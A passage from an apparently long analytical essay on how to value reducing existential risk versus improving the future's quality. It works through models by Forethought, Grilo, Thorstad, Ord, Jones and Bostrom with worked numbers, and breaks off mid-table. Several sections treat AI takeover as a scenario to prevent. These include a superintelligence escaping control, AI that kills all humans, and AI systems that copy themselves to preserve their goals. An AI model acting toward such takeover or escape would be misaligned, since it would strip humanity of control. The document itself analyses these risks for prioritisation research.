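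The two factors can also be negatively correlated. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability an AI can get from a given number of calculations. If the best possible algorithms are far more efficient than today's, AI may become dangerous faster, which raises the risk of takeover. But a civilisation that survives could create more value with each calculation. Preventing a takeover would therefore tend to save the futures with the most potential.

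Suppose high and low efficiency are equally likely. With high efficiency, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and a surviving future is worth 15% of the best feasible future. With low efficiency, the risk is 10% and a surviving future is worth 5% of that same best future. Three-quarters of catastrophes then happen in the high-efficiency case, so a future rescued from catastrophe is worth 12.5% on average, while the average surviving future is worth about 9.4%.

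Forethought calls the question debatable but gives more weight to the argument that rescued worlds are worse than average, because nobody knows how strongly efficiency is related to either risk or value. No one has observed a civilisation being rescued from AI-caused extinction, so there are no cases from which to estimate either relationship. The argument from competence has the advantage of applying to pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. A person could reasonably use an R somewhat below F for most risks, but a discount as large as the one in the two-world example needs its own evidence.

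One commenter on Trammell's post had often used this kind of reasoning to compare projects but wasn't sure it had ever produced a useful conclusion. The reasoning is probably most useful for comparing projects that address very different dangers. For two similar AI safety projects, the difference in R is likely to be smaller than the error in estimating what either achieves.

### When survival is unlikely

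The chance of survival also affects what the surviving worlds are like. If S is 80%, events went roughly as expected in most of them. If S is 1%, something unexpected has probably happened in almost all of them. Perhaps a small group used AI to seize power, attacks on data centres stopped AI development, or civilisation collapsed and most technical knowledge was lost. Raising F then means improving these unusual worlds, because the familiar ones end in catastrophe.

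This makes the effects of an action harder to predict, since current trends and institutions are a poor guide to a world that survived against expectations. Survival would also be evidence about moral questions. If humanity survived because human minds had some special quality that machines could not reproduce, people might have reason to think that this quality matters morally, and perhaps that animals without it matter less.

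Strange worlds also differ from each other, so an action that helps in one may do harm in another. Suppose governments as competent as we expect would fail to prevent an AI catastrophe. Humanity might still survive because governments turned out to be unusually wise and acted on early warnings, or because they were so foolish that they started a war that halted AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies might raise the value of the future by 5 percentage points in surviving worlds where governments were wise and lower it by 5 where they were foolish. The reform would then raise F by one point if 60% of surviving worlds had wise governments, but lower it by one point if only 40% did.

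The event that saves the world, such as a war, may also undo earlier reforms. A law that protects digital minds is of little use if the government that passed it collapses in the war. If such upheavals erase a reform in half of the surviving worlds, its benefit is halved. With S at 1%, a reform that would otherwise raise F by one percentage point then adds half a basis point of future value. With S at 80% and no upheaval, the same reform would add 80 basis points.

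Surviving worlds can be ordinary even when survival is unlikely. If survival depended only on the random numbers used to start training one AI system, and 1% of them led to a safe system, the surviving worlds would be ordinary apart from that luck. But few people who expect catastrophe think it depends on a single random draw. Most expect it because of how companies and governments behave, or because controlling a superintelligence is so difficult. Survival would then require larger surprises.

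Forethought offers a way to compare work on the two factors at different odds. Moorhouse and Attubato assume that a unit of effort shifts the log odds of an outcome by the same amount, whatever the starting probability p. The probability then rises in proportion to p(1 − p), so effort achieves most when the outcome could go either way and least when it is almost certain or almost impossible. For simplicity, they treat flourishing as a chance f that a surviving future is mostly great. If s is the chance of survival and a unit of effort moves both log odds equally, work on quality gains this many times as much as work on survival:

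f(1 − f)s / s(1 − s)f = (1 − f) / (1 − s)

With f at 10%, the ratio is 4.5 when s is 80% but only 0.91 when s is 1%. Working on quality therefore has no advantage when s is 1%, even without allowing for strange worlds.

They add a penalty for outcomes that may already be settled. Lobbying a city council achieves little if the mayor has already decided how everyone will vote, even if an outsider who doesn't know the mayor's view would give the bill a 50% chance. If the probability p of an outcome is uncertain, the expected value of p(1 − p) is the mean of p times one minus the mean, minus the variance of p. This is 0.25 when p is certainly 50%, but zero when p is equally likely to be 0 or 100%. Under Moorhouse's own guesses about flourishing, the penalty reduces the expected effect of effort by about 60%, mostly because great futures could be almost inevitable or almost impossible. The penalty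 for survival is smaller, partly because nuclear near misses already show that survival isn't guaranteed. The adjustment makes work on survival look about twice as good relative to work on flourishing. Moorhouse considers a factor of two small when everything else is so uncertain.

### Whether rescued worlds are barely better than extinction

Vasco Grilo takes the doubt about rescued worlds much further in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024). Grilo accepts that the future has enormous expected value, about 10<sup>52</sup> lives by his estimate, but denies that reducing extinction risk in the next few decades gains a proportional share of it. Preventing extinction makes worthless futures less likely, but according to Grilo, nearly all of that probability moves to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which humanity dies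 out a little later. He compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars.

If Grilo is right, R is close to zero for any action against extinction. Suppose a project raises the chance of getting through the next decade by one percentage point. At an R of 10%, it gains 10 basis points of future value. If 99% of the rescued worlds perish soon afterwards, the gain falls to 0.1 basis points. Grilo's version is far more extreme, because the project would have to raise the chance of reaching the best futures by so little that the tiny increase cancels out their astronomical value.

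In reply, Cotton-Barratt imagines a new 1% risk that the universe ends immediately. This would clearly reduce the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing the risk would restore that 1%. Anyone who rejects the same conclusion about extinction has to argue that the risk is astronomically small, that extinction differs from the example in some important way, or that the future isn't so valuable.

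Grilo agrees about the example but thinks such a risk would be practically impossible to remove, because removing a risk gets harder as the time available shrinks and the danger grows. That may be true, but the difficulty of reducing a risk doesn't show that a successful reduction would achieve little. Grilo also guesses that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million, far below the estimates in most surveys. A chance that low would by itself make prevention much less valuable.

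Cotton-Barratt's other example is childbirth. Birth is about 0.0001% of a life, but medical care during it can raise life expectancy by far more than that, because a baby who survives will probably live for decades. He thinks civilisation may be in a similarly dangerous early period. Grilo answers that the next year is a far smaller fraction of the future than birth is of a life. But the size of the fraction matters less than what happens after the danger, and a longer future doesn't make a rescued civilisation any more likely to die the following year.

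If S rises from 80% to 81% and the chance of surviving later centuries stays at 50%, the chance of reaching the far future rises from 40% to 40.5%. That gain would disappear if the later chance fell to about 49.4%. Some fall is plausible, because a world that needed rescuing is probably more dangerous than average. Cotton-Barratt accepts that some rescued worlds would perish a little later, but calls it a wild assumption that all of them would. Grilo replies that he doesn't assume this, only that the share reaching the best futures is negligible.

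Grilo's best evidence is that the measured benefits of health and development programmes seem to fade within decades or at most a few centuries. But the world would have continued without those programmes, and other people and events can gradually make up the difference, which can't happen after extinction. The evidence gives some reason to doubt claims that a new law or institution, for example, would permanently improve F, but it is much less relevant to survival.

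Moorhouse's comment on the post describes a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island who must spend a dangerous week on a raft to reach the nearest port. If they survive the week, they can expect a normal lifespan, so making the raft safer adds decades to their life expectancy. In a variation, the castaway can wait two months for a ship that is certain to come, but the wait permanently damages their health. Actions to prevent AI takeover may likewise improve the chance of survival while making the surviving future less valuable.

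### Actions that change both factors

Some actions raise both S and F because they make a well-run world more likely. In the two-world example, the expected value is 0.98 × 19% = 18.62% if the world is well run and 0.62 × 1% = 0.62% if it is badly run, so moving one percentage point of probability from the badly run world to the well-run one gains 18 basis points. To gain as much by preventing the same share of catastrophes in each world, a funder would have to eliminate almost half of all catastrophes, raising S by about 9.5 percentage points. The shift in probability raises S by only 0.36 percentage points, so a funder who counted only survival would see a small part of the benefit.

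Trammell gave the example of moral circle expansion, which has this advantage and means persuading people to extend moral concern to more beings, such as animals. If it succeeds, there may be fewer wars, and the future will also be kinder, so the worlds it saves are disproportionately good.

MacAskill makes a similar case for putting responsible people in charge of AI companies and governments, since they would make better decisions about takeover, bioweapons, digital rights and much else. Suppose the earlier model, in which value is a product of factors, has five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 1/32, or about 3.1%. Raising one factor's average from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this to 3.75%, and dividing the same improvement equally among all five increases it to 3.80%. But an action that raises all five averages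 to 0.6 increases it to 7.8%. Finding an action that improves all the factors therefore matters much more than spreading a fixed improvement across them.

In the same model, correlation between the factors raises the expected product even if no factor is better on average. If all five always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, or about 16.7%. This implies that one decision-maker who might get everything right could be better than many who will each get something wrong. MacAskill says this argument needs careful handling because centralised power has a terrible record. Independence between decision-makers also protects against futures worse than extinction, which the model leaves out because its values run only from 0 to 1.

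Preventing AI takeover is the most important case, and a funder can score it with the earlier ledger without assigning it to either factor. The ledger had a 2% chance of extinction, an 18% chance of a takeover worth 1%, and an 80% chance of a human-led future worth 10%, for a total of 8.18%. Suppose a single international project to build superintelligence would reduce the chance of takeover from 18% to 8%. If the futures that avoided takeover this way were as good as other human-led ones, the gain would be 0.1 × (10% − 1%), or 90 basis points. But worlds that were heading for takeover may have careless companies and weak governments. If their human-led futures are worth only 4%, the gain falls to 0.1 × (4% − 1%), or 30 basis points.

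The project might also concentrate power. The human-led futures now contribute 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 4% = 8.4%, so if the project makes all of them more than about 3.6% worse, it does more harm than good. MacAskill thinks plans for a single project look worse once people consider the quality of the future as well as safety.

Research on which values to give AI systems could improve several outcomes at once. Suppose it halves the chance of takeover to 9%, with the rescued futures again worth 4%. Suppose it also raises the value of the original human-led futures from 10% to 10.5% and the value of any remaining takeover from 1% to 2%, because even an AI that escapes control keeps some of the values it was given. The gains are:

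| Change | Calculation | Gain in basis points of future value |
|---|---|---|
| Some takeovers become human-led futures | 0.09 × (4% − 1%) | 27 |
| The original human-led futures improve | 0.8 × (10.5% − 10%) | 40 |
| The remaining takeovers improve | 0.09 × (2% − 1%) | 9 |
| Total | 8.94% − 8.18% | 76 |

To avoid double counting, the better takeover counts only in the 9% of worlds where a takeover still happens.

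## Risks after this century and the shape of the future

A civilisation that avoids takeover and extinction this century still has to survive all the later ones. To derive S × F, Forethought divides by q, the chance of surviving those later centuries, which MacAskill and Trammell assume is the same for every action being compared. Dividing by q doesn't affect the comparison of S with F, but the result no longer shows how much either is worth. If every century is as dangerous as this one may be, even removing all of this century's risk adds surprisingly little value.

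### A constant risk in every century

Toby Ord devised a simple model of this problem, and the philosopher David Thorstad develops it in *High risk, low reward*. Each century that civilisation completes is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing has value after extinction. The chance of completing one century is 1 − r, the chance of completing two is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

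v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Suppose someone could remove all of this century's risk but none of the risk in later centuries. A civilisation that survives this century gains v, the value of one century, and then has the same prospects as before, worth 4v, so surviving the century is worth 5v. With the present 80% chance of survival, the future is worth 0.8 × 5v = 4v. Without this century's risk, it is worth 5v, so the gain is exactly v.

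If every century is worth v and carries the same risk r, eliminating this century's risk gains the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Surviving this century is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r, where the first term is this century's value and the second is the expected value of later centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, which gains f × r × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk therefore gains half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

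Many people who think existential risk is high also think that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second, because a civilisation in constant danger probably has a short future. But his model uses the same risk, r, for this century and every later one. If the two risks differ, completing this century is worth v divided by the later risk, so only pessimism about later centuries makes survival less valuable, however dangerous this century is.

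Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries become more valuable than this one. The following table shows the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one. Value could grow cubically if civilisation settled space in all directions at a constant speed.

| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk per century |
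|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 |

Growth helps much more when risk is low, because civilisation is then more likely to reach the later, more valuable centuries. Longer-lasting safety measures help less than one might expect. If each century is worth v, cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% forever adds only five-ninths of v to the expected value of the future.

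### The time of perils

Survival becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which takes its name from a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk will stay high for a few centuries and then fall to a very low level if civilisation survives. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and let V<sub>safe</sub> be the value of a future that starts once they are over. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains:

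fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>V<sub>safe</sub>

The part before the plus sign is value gained during the dangerous period, which never exceeds one century. In the other part, fr is the rise in the chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. With a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk gains the following number of centuries:

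| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and later centuries are very safe. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying. One will be safe after surviving the weekend, and so has good reason to spend heavily on protection. The other must survive a year to be safe, will almost certainly die before then, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

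Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall:

- **Wisdom:** humanity may learn to handle powerful technology. Thorstad expects some improvement but nothing like a thousandfold fall in risk. India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a government that represented everyone would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of theirs does.
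- **Wealth:** in a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until risk approaches zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and engineered pandemics come from new technology. It also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.
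- **Space settlement:** other planets would protect civilisation from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

These objections weaken the case that risk will fall rapidly, but they don't show that it will stay high. A constant 20% risk per century is also a strong claim, since it implies only an 11% chance of surviving the next thousand years. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period by giving one entity enough control to manage every other risk.

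Someone unsure how long the danger will last, or how far it will then fall, should average the gains across the possibilities. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, that possibility alone adds 16 centuries to the average. Thorstad's argument therefore works best against people who are confident that risk will stay high, or who distrust small probabilities of huge outcomes.

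### What later risk does to a basis point

In the constant-risk model, one basis point less risk this century raises S from 80% to 80.01%. Completing the century is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.0005v, or 5 basis points of a century. It is also 1.25 basis points of the future's current expected value of 4v. If later centuries are safer, the gain in centuries grows but its share of expected value stays the same:

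| Later risk per century | Current expected value | Gain in basis points of a century | Gain in basis points of current expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 80v | 100 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 800v | 1,000 | 1.25 |

The share stays at 1.25 because S rises by the same proportion, 0.01 / 80, however long the future lasts.

The number of centuries gained affects how reducing risk compares with present-day causes. Suppose a health programme raises this century's value by 10 basis points, and the same money could instead reduce this century's risk by one basis point. The health programme is twice as good if the risk in each later century is 20%, but reducing this century's risk is ten times as good if the later risk is 1%.

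In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) shows the same effect in an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagine spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. If that risk is 0.014% per century and ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, the programme costs about $18 per life-year saved. When Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to about $7,100. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to about $35,000. His benchmark for the best global health programmes is about $100, so which cause looks better depends on the later risk.

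The level of risk after this century doesn't determine whether improving S or F is worth more. Making every century 1% better raises the expected value of the future by 1%, and so does raising S from 80% to 80.8%. Each change adds 0.04v if later risk is 20% and 8v if it is 0.1%.

The comparison changes if an improvement in quality also lowers later risk. If later risk is 1%, a reform that makes every century 1% better gains 0.8v. If the reform also cuts later risk to 0.99%, the gain doubles to about 1.6v. MacAskill and Trammell say in a footnote to Forethought's paper that efforts to reduce later risk would probably resemble work on F more than work on this century's survival, so including them would strengthen the case for F. That seems plausible for better political institutions, but an agency that controls dangerous technology this century might also last and lower later risk, and that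 extra benefit would count in favor of work on S.

A high constant risk causes a different problem for the derivation, which discards futures that survive this century but end within about a billion years. With a 20% risk per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros, so the derivation discards practically every future that survives this century. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk below two in a million per century. Anyone who expects high risk to continue should multiply S by the expected value of getting through this century, including futures that end early. The comparison of S with F still works, but the far future may no longer account for most of the total value.

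### Rethink Priorities' extended model

Muñoz Morán's *Technical Report* for Rethink Priorities divides time into years and lets risk and value change along several paths. It also adds persistence, the number of years for which an action keeps the risk down. In one example, extinction risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. If the world can last at most 10,000 years, halving the risk for the next five years gains about 28.6 years of present-day value, or about 0.56% of the future's expected value.

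Muñoz Morán also calculates the value of reducing risk by "one basis point" in 20 scenarios, meaning a relative cut of one ten-thousandth. A 20% risk would fall to 19.998%, which raises the chance of survival by only a fifth of a basis point in the usual sense. The following results are in years of present-day value, for cuts that last five years. In the "two filters" scenario, a second dangerous period follows a safer one. Logistic growth is rapid at first but levels off at a maximum.

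| Risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two filters | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradually falling | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The same cut in risk can be worth about four hours of the present world or more than 50,000 years of it. A second dangerous period lowers the value of the cut by less than a fifth. If the cut lasts 2,000 years, a second period can raise its value, because the cut then reduces the risk in both periods.

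If risk and value stay constant, making a risk reduction last longer has diminishing returns. A reduction that lasts 50 years is worth almost ten times as much as one that lasts five, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises its value by only about half. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions will reduce risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later. The growth curves and risk levels are assumptions, so the table is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating a project's value. The model also leaves out efforts to improve the quality of the future.

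### The future as an area

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, includes both kinds of effort by drawing the future as a curve. The height of the curve is the value of civilisation at each moment, and the area under it is the total value. For any one future, this area is its duration multiplied by its average value. Ord then describes four simple ways to change the curve:

- An advancement makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount of time.
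- A speed-up makes everything happen faster by a fixed proportion.
- A gain raises value by the same amount at every moment.
- An enhancement raises value by the same proportion at every moment.

Suppose civilisation lasts 1,000 centuries. Its value is 1 unit per century today, 10 on average and 15 at the end, for a total of 10,000 units. If faster progress doesn't change the date on which civilisation ends, the four changes have these effects:

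| Change | Example | Units added | Units added if the future lasts twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Progress comes one year sooner | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Speed-up | Progress is 1% faster | 49.5 | 99 |
| Gain | Value is 0.01 units per century higher | 10 | 20 |
| Enhancement | Value is 1% higher | 100 | 200 |

If a dying sun or an asteroid ends civilisation, the end date might stay fixed. An advancement then effectively replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, so its value doesn't depend on how long the future lasts. But if civilisation destroys itself with a technology it will eventually invent, faster progress brings the end date closer. In that case, the advancement causes a loss of 0.01 units and the speed-up causes a loss of 99.

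Preventing a near-term catastrophe has almost the same effect on expected value as an enhancement. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the whole future by 1.25%. Ord thinks it is hard for advancements to match this. If civilisation would last a million years, bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by a millionth of its current level, yet it might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year.

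S × F separates the chance of survival from everything else. A 1% enhancement raises an F of 10% to 10.1%, while gains, speed-ups and advancements change F by whatever they add to the area. F alone isn't enough to tell which of the four changes occurred, or which would matter more in a longer future. F also combines duration and quality, so a billion years at one level of value counts the same as 100 million years at ten times that level.

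The boundary between S and F also doesn't match the one between duration and average value. Extinction this century and a permanent, worthless dictatorship both count as failures to survive, but extinction shortens the future, while the dictatorship leaves it long and lowers its average value to almost nothing. Extinction in the year 5000 would also shorten the future, but it belongs to q.

A future's total value can be split into its duration and its average value over that time. MacAskill thinks duration may be close to all or nothing, because civilisation will probably either end within a thousand years or last for billions. Average value could fall anywhere between the best and the worst possible. A sharp line between catastrophe and survival therefore suits duration much better than average value. If longer futures also tend to be better, multiplying the average duration by the average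 value underestimates the expected total. Suppose a future is equally likely to last 1 unit of time at an average value of 1 or 10 units at an average value of 10. Its expected total is 50.5, but multiplying the two averages gives only 30.25.

### Whether improvements wash out

A gain or an enhancement keeps its full value only if it lasts and wouldn't have happened anyway. A scientist who makes a discovery ten years before someone else would have has at most advanced progress. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably made it happen earlier rather than made it possible. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets these conditions more easily, because the loss would be permanent by definition.

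The "wash out" objection is that the effects of almost everything except extinction fade over time, including the effects of improvements. Even the effects of world wars and global dictatorships may fade over thousands of years. A 1% improvement that lasts for 1,000 centuries adds as much value as 10 average centuries. If it instead shrinks by a tenth each century, it adds only a tenth of an average century in total.

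In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi point out that this objection doesn't support Maxipok either. If all differences between surviving civilisations fade, the only lasting difference we can make is whether some civilisation of human origin survives. An AI takeover would usually leave such a civilisation, even if the AIs killed all humans. Someone who dismisses work on F for this reason would also have to dismiss much of the long-term case for AI alignment.

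Their main reply is that some changes may become locked in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill sets three conditions for such a change: it could easily have gone another way, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and it predictably affects the expected value of even the distant future.

AGI could make a society's values last by enforcing a constitution indefinitely. Human officials die and their successors may disagree with them, but an AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Space settlement could also make values last. If groups can defend star systems against much stronger attackers, the first division of territory might last, along with the values of whoever received each part. Vast distances would favour the defenders, who could also surround themselves with dust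 or threaten to destroy the resources.

Earlier and shorter-lived events could then matter too. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can at first hold power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and gains AGI before those twenty years end. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. But in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill says he is not very confident that such events will happen.

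F can matter even if lock-in is uncertain. If there is a 10% chance that the 1% improvement becomes permanent and a 90% chance that it fades as before, its expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09 average centuries. The chance of wash-out therefore lowers the improvement's value by about 90%, from 10 average centuries to 1.09. A harmful change could also become permanent, so a reformer needs good reason to think the reform is an improvement.

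The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that MacAskill combines two very different processes. In the first, an immortal ruler with stable values takes over the world and suppresses every alternative. In the second, many groups keep competing until the values that spread most successfully become the most common. Today's choices could matter enormously in the first case, since they may determine who rules, but in the second the result may be much the same whatever people do now, and so fail MacAskill's first condition.

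Lock-in could also reduce later risk. An institution able to enforce its rules for millions of years could probably prevent wars and engineered pandemics, so it might end the time of perils as well as make a change in F permanent. Work on both S and F would then be very valuable. But if later risk fell for a different reason, such as settlement across many distant star systems, while values and institutions kept changing, a rise in S would keep its full value and an improvement in F would fade.

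## The same sum in money and life-years for people alive now

Someone who cares only about people alive today has little reason to care whether institutions last for a million years. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts only effects on people who already exist, and impersonal if it also counts everyone who might live later. S × F works with either kind of view. For people alive now, S is the chance that they survive the arrival of advanced AI, and F is the length and quality of life they can expect if they do. F can then be measured in years of life or dollars instead of as a share of the best feasible future.

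### Break-even in years of life

Suppose a person has 40 years left without advanced AI, and 100 years left with it if it goes well. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With AI, the person can expect S × 100 years, where S is the chance of survival, so building it lengthens their expected life whenever S is above 40%. At S = 80%, they can expect 80 years, twice as many as without AI.

In a catastrophe, this person loses 40 years of life compared with a world without AI, or 100 years compared with a good AI future. The 100 years already include the 40, so adding them would give an impossible loss of 140 years.

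Both kinds of gain can be measured in years. If the good outcome gives the person 100 years, raising S from 80% to 81% adds one year to their expected life. Extending the good outcome to 101 years adds 0.8 years, because the person has only an 80% chance of reaching it.

The break-even point depends on how many years a person has left. If a good AI future gives everyone 100 years, someone with 10 years left gains from AI whenever S is above 10%, while someone with 70 years left needs S to be above 70%. The break-even point also depends on how bad failure is. If a failed launch left people with 20 more years on average instead of none, someone with 40 years left would break even at S = 25%.

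### The value of a statistical life

Economists put a price on small risks of death using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life for this group, but it doesn't mean that any of them would accept $10 million to die. US government agencies use about that figure, or more, when they assess safety rules.

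In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies it to AI and calculates that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each American. That is more than average output per person, which is about $85,000 a year. But it reflects the value of a whole remaining life, and people could spread the payment over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a basis point of risk is worth $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion to the country, nearly five times the highest price that donors and forum users had named.

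Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a rough check. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans cut back their activity enough to lose nearly 4% of a year's output. This suggests people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk, although Jones acknowledges 4% may not have been the right amount.

How much to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. The person gives no weight to future generations. At the best level of spending:

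safety spending / consumption = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Annual consumption is about $56,000 a person, so a remaining life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

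In the full calculation, Jones starts from a 1% risk and assumes that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output in each of the ten years.

| Case | Best spending, share of output | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
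| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making spending more effective can raise or lower the best budget. If spending a year's output would remove 50% of the removable risk instead of 20%, each dollar buys more safety and the best budget rises from 7.2% to 15.8% of output. At 80%, it falls to 12.5%, because a smaller sum is enough to remove most of that risk. The best budget is zero if spending hardly reduces the risk or the risk is already very low, as happened in a third of the 10 million simulations in which Jones varied the assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output across all the simulations and was at least 1% in about two-thirds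 of them.

These percentages look too high given the value of life used to calculate them. In the baseline, ten years of spending cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model counts ten years of forgone consumption as one. If we count all ten, the first dollar of spending buys about 41 cents' worth of safety, and the best baseline budget is zero. At an initial risk of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth. The figure of $100,000 a person is unaffected, but it measures what safety is worth, and justifying a large budget would take better evidence of how much safety money can buy.

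### Growth against extinction

That model takes it for granted that somebody will build advanced AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, had already asked whether anyone should, using a single utility function for higher consumption and for extinction. A utility function gives each year of life a score that depends on how much a person consumes, and death scores zero. Let U<sub>0</sub> be total expected utility without AI, U<sub>AI</sub> the total if AI succeeds, and δ a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. Building AI is worthwhile if:

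(1 − δ) × U<sub>AI</sub> > U<sub>0</sub>

Since 1 − δ is the chance of survival, the left side is S × F in units of utility. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U<sub>0</sub> / U<sub>AI</sub>, just as it was 1 − 40/100 = 60% for the person with 40 years left.

The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so there is no upper limit. When γ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The highest acceptable risks of extinction are:

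| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones sets the value of a year of life today at six times a year's consumption. When γ is 2, a year today scores 6 and no year can score above 7. Even infinite wealth can therefore add only one point to a year, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that point, so infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%.

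Longer lives don't hit this ceiling, because each extra year adds another 6 or 7 points. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units". If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would still be about 26%. So for people alive now, most of the case for accepting a substantial risk comes from medicine. A forecast that AI will make everyone rich adds little unless γ is close to 1.

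In a simpler version, the danger continues for as long as people use AI. If AI raises growth to 10% a year at an annual extinction risk of 1%, a society with γ at 1 should use it for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. A society with γ at 2 should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, neither society should use AI at all. Jones made up both annual risks for illustration, and nobody knows the true risk to within a factor of two.

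### When to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) shows that life-years alone can support much larger gambles. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within roughly a century unless medicine improves greatly. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live about 1,400 more years.

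Launching immediately raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after the launch is also better, the limit is higher. The following table gives the highest risk at which launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy. The middle row uses the 100 years from the earlier example.

| Years left if AI succeeds | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
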